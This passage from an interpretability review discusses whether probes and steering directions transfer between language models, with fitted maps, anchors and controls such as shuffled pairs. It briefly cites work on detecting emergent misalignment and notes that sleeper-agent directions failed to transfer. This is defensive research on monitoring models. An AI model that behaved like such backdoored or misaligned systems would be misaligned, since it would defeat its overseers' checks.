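On TruthfulQA, the transferred probes did only slightly better than the models' own answers would. Probes trained on the model they were tested on used additional information, which seems to have transferred poorly. Bakker and Louizos also found that correct-answer probes transferred better to models that answered more accurately, as one would expect if the probes were partly detecting the letter the model chose. Less accurate models might instead represent the correct answer differently, and these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

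Finally, a flexible map can make two models' activations agree even when the models don't represent concepts in the same way. When B's width is at least the number of fitting texts, a linear map can usually reproduce A's activations on those texts exactly, even if the two models read different texts. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted maps with up to 4.2 million parameters (2,048 × 2,048) to only 128 texts. It therefore tested the maps on 32 held-out texts, checking whether each mapped activation was closest to the other model's activation for the same text. The maps succeeded 70% to 97% of the time, compared with 3% by chance, and the best one connected Mamba with a transformer. Overfitting can't explain that result, but if the 32 texts covered different topics, the maps needed to preserve only coarse information to pass.

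Even a map that predicts well on new text may not show that two models arrange concepts alike. As with realignment, fitting a ridge map in effect trains a new probe on B, with the old probe's scores as labels. The new probe can work whenever B encodes the property linearly, even if B arranges everything else differently.

### Controls that separate these explanations

Researchers can test each explanation by removing one ingredient from the transfer or by giving a simpler method the same task.

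| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it tests | Studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | Fits the map on activations from mismatched texts | The map is flexible enough to fit anything | *Thinking in Different Spaces*; Duan, for updates to one model |
| Unrelated fitting text | Fits the map on text that doesn't involve the concept | The map learned the concept from its fitting text | Sadeghi and Becker; Lee and colleagues, with vocabulary alone |
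| Text-only classifier | Trains a classifier on the words and tests it on the same examples | Both models represent a surface cue | Lee and Kondor; Tsatsos, for successors of one model |
| Labels from the old probe | Trains a new probe on B, using the old probe's output on A as labels | B merely encodes the property | Part of every ridge transfer, but not a common separate test |

*Thinking in Different Spaces* fitted ridge maps for 20 pairs of models, 19 of them from different families. The maps explained about half of the variation in the receiving model's activations. Shuffling the targets, so that the texts no longer matched, lowered R² to about −0.22, which is worse than always guessing the average activation. The original fit therefore depended on matched texts and wasn't just overfitting. But this control can't rule out that the maps rely on surface cues, because shuffling breaks the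 correspondence between words as well as between concepts.

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) used similar controls to test whether one Pythia model could use another's activations to answer multi-step questions. Adding translated activations to the receiving model's own gave no reliable improvement. Replacing the model's activations with translated ones gave far worse results than leaving them alone, and so did replacing them with shuffled translations or random vectors of the same size. Chen and colleagues had successfully moved probes between Pythia models, so translation may preserve the information a probe uses without producing activations that the receiving model can compute with.

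Steering experiments need a further control because any large push can change a model's behaviour. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares each direction with others of the same length: a random one, one at right angles to it, and one from the wrong layer or model. It counts an effect as specific only if every alternative produces less than half of that effect. The study also tests how well its transferred directions classify examples, but it transfers them with the formula for steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker found that this formula can ruin a probe, so a poor classification score could come from the formula rather than a difference between the models.

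The control with the old probe's labels is most informative when the two methods use different text. Suppose a researcher fits a map on neutral text and uses it to carry over to B a probe that detects harmful requests. The researcher also runs the old probe on unlabelled requests, some of them harmful, and trains a new probe on B using the old probe's scores as labels. If the carried and new probes perform equally well, the correspondence in neutral text extends to harmful requests, which supports a shared arrangement. If only the new probe works, B encodes harmfulness, but the researcher couldn't locate it from neutral text. The old probe's mistakes affect both methods, so this comparison is fairer than one with a probe trained on true labels.

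Methods that can't adapt to a particular probe provide better evidence for the strong version. Sadeghi and Becker's Procrustes maps, for example, usually did about as well as their ridge maps. Anchored probes provide even stronger evidence, because they involve no fitted map between models. The sleeper-agent directions that failed to transfer between base models were applied without a map or anchors, so their failure is not evidence against a shared arrangement.

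Bakker and Louizos also tried to match anchor texts between models without knowing which was which, using only the distances among them. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Probes that used this partial matching kept more than 90% of their original AUROC. The distances among examples must be similar enough across models to identify many individual texts, although they could reflect topic or wording as well as more abstract concepts.

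The agreement is incomplete even with anchors, as the failed transfer of the maths probes to GPT-OSS-20B showed. A probe can also transfer well from a small model to a large one when the reverse transfer fails. On MMLU, a probe from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe. In the other direction, transfer was near chance, and even the smaller model's own probe scored only 0.682.
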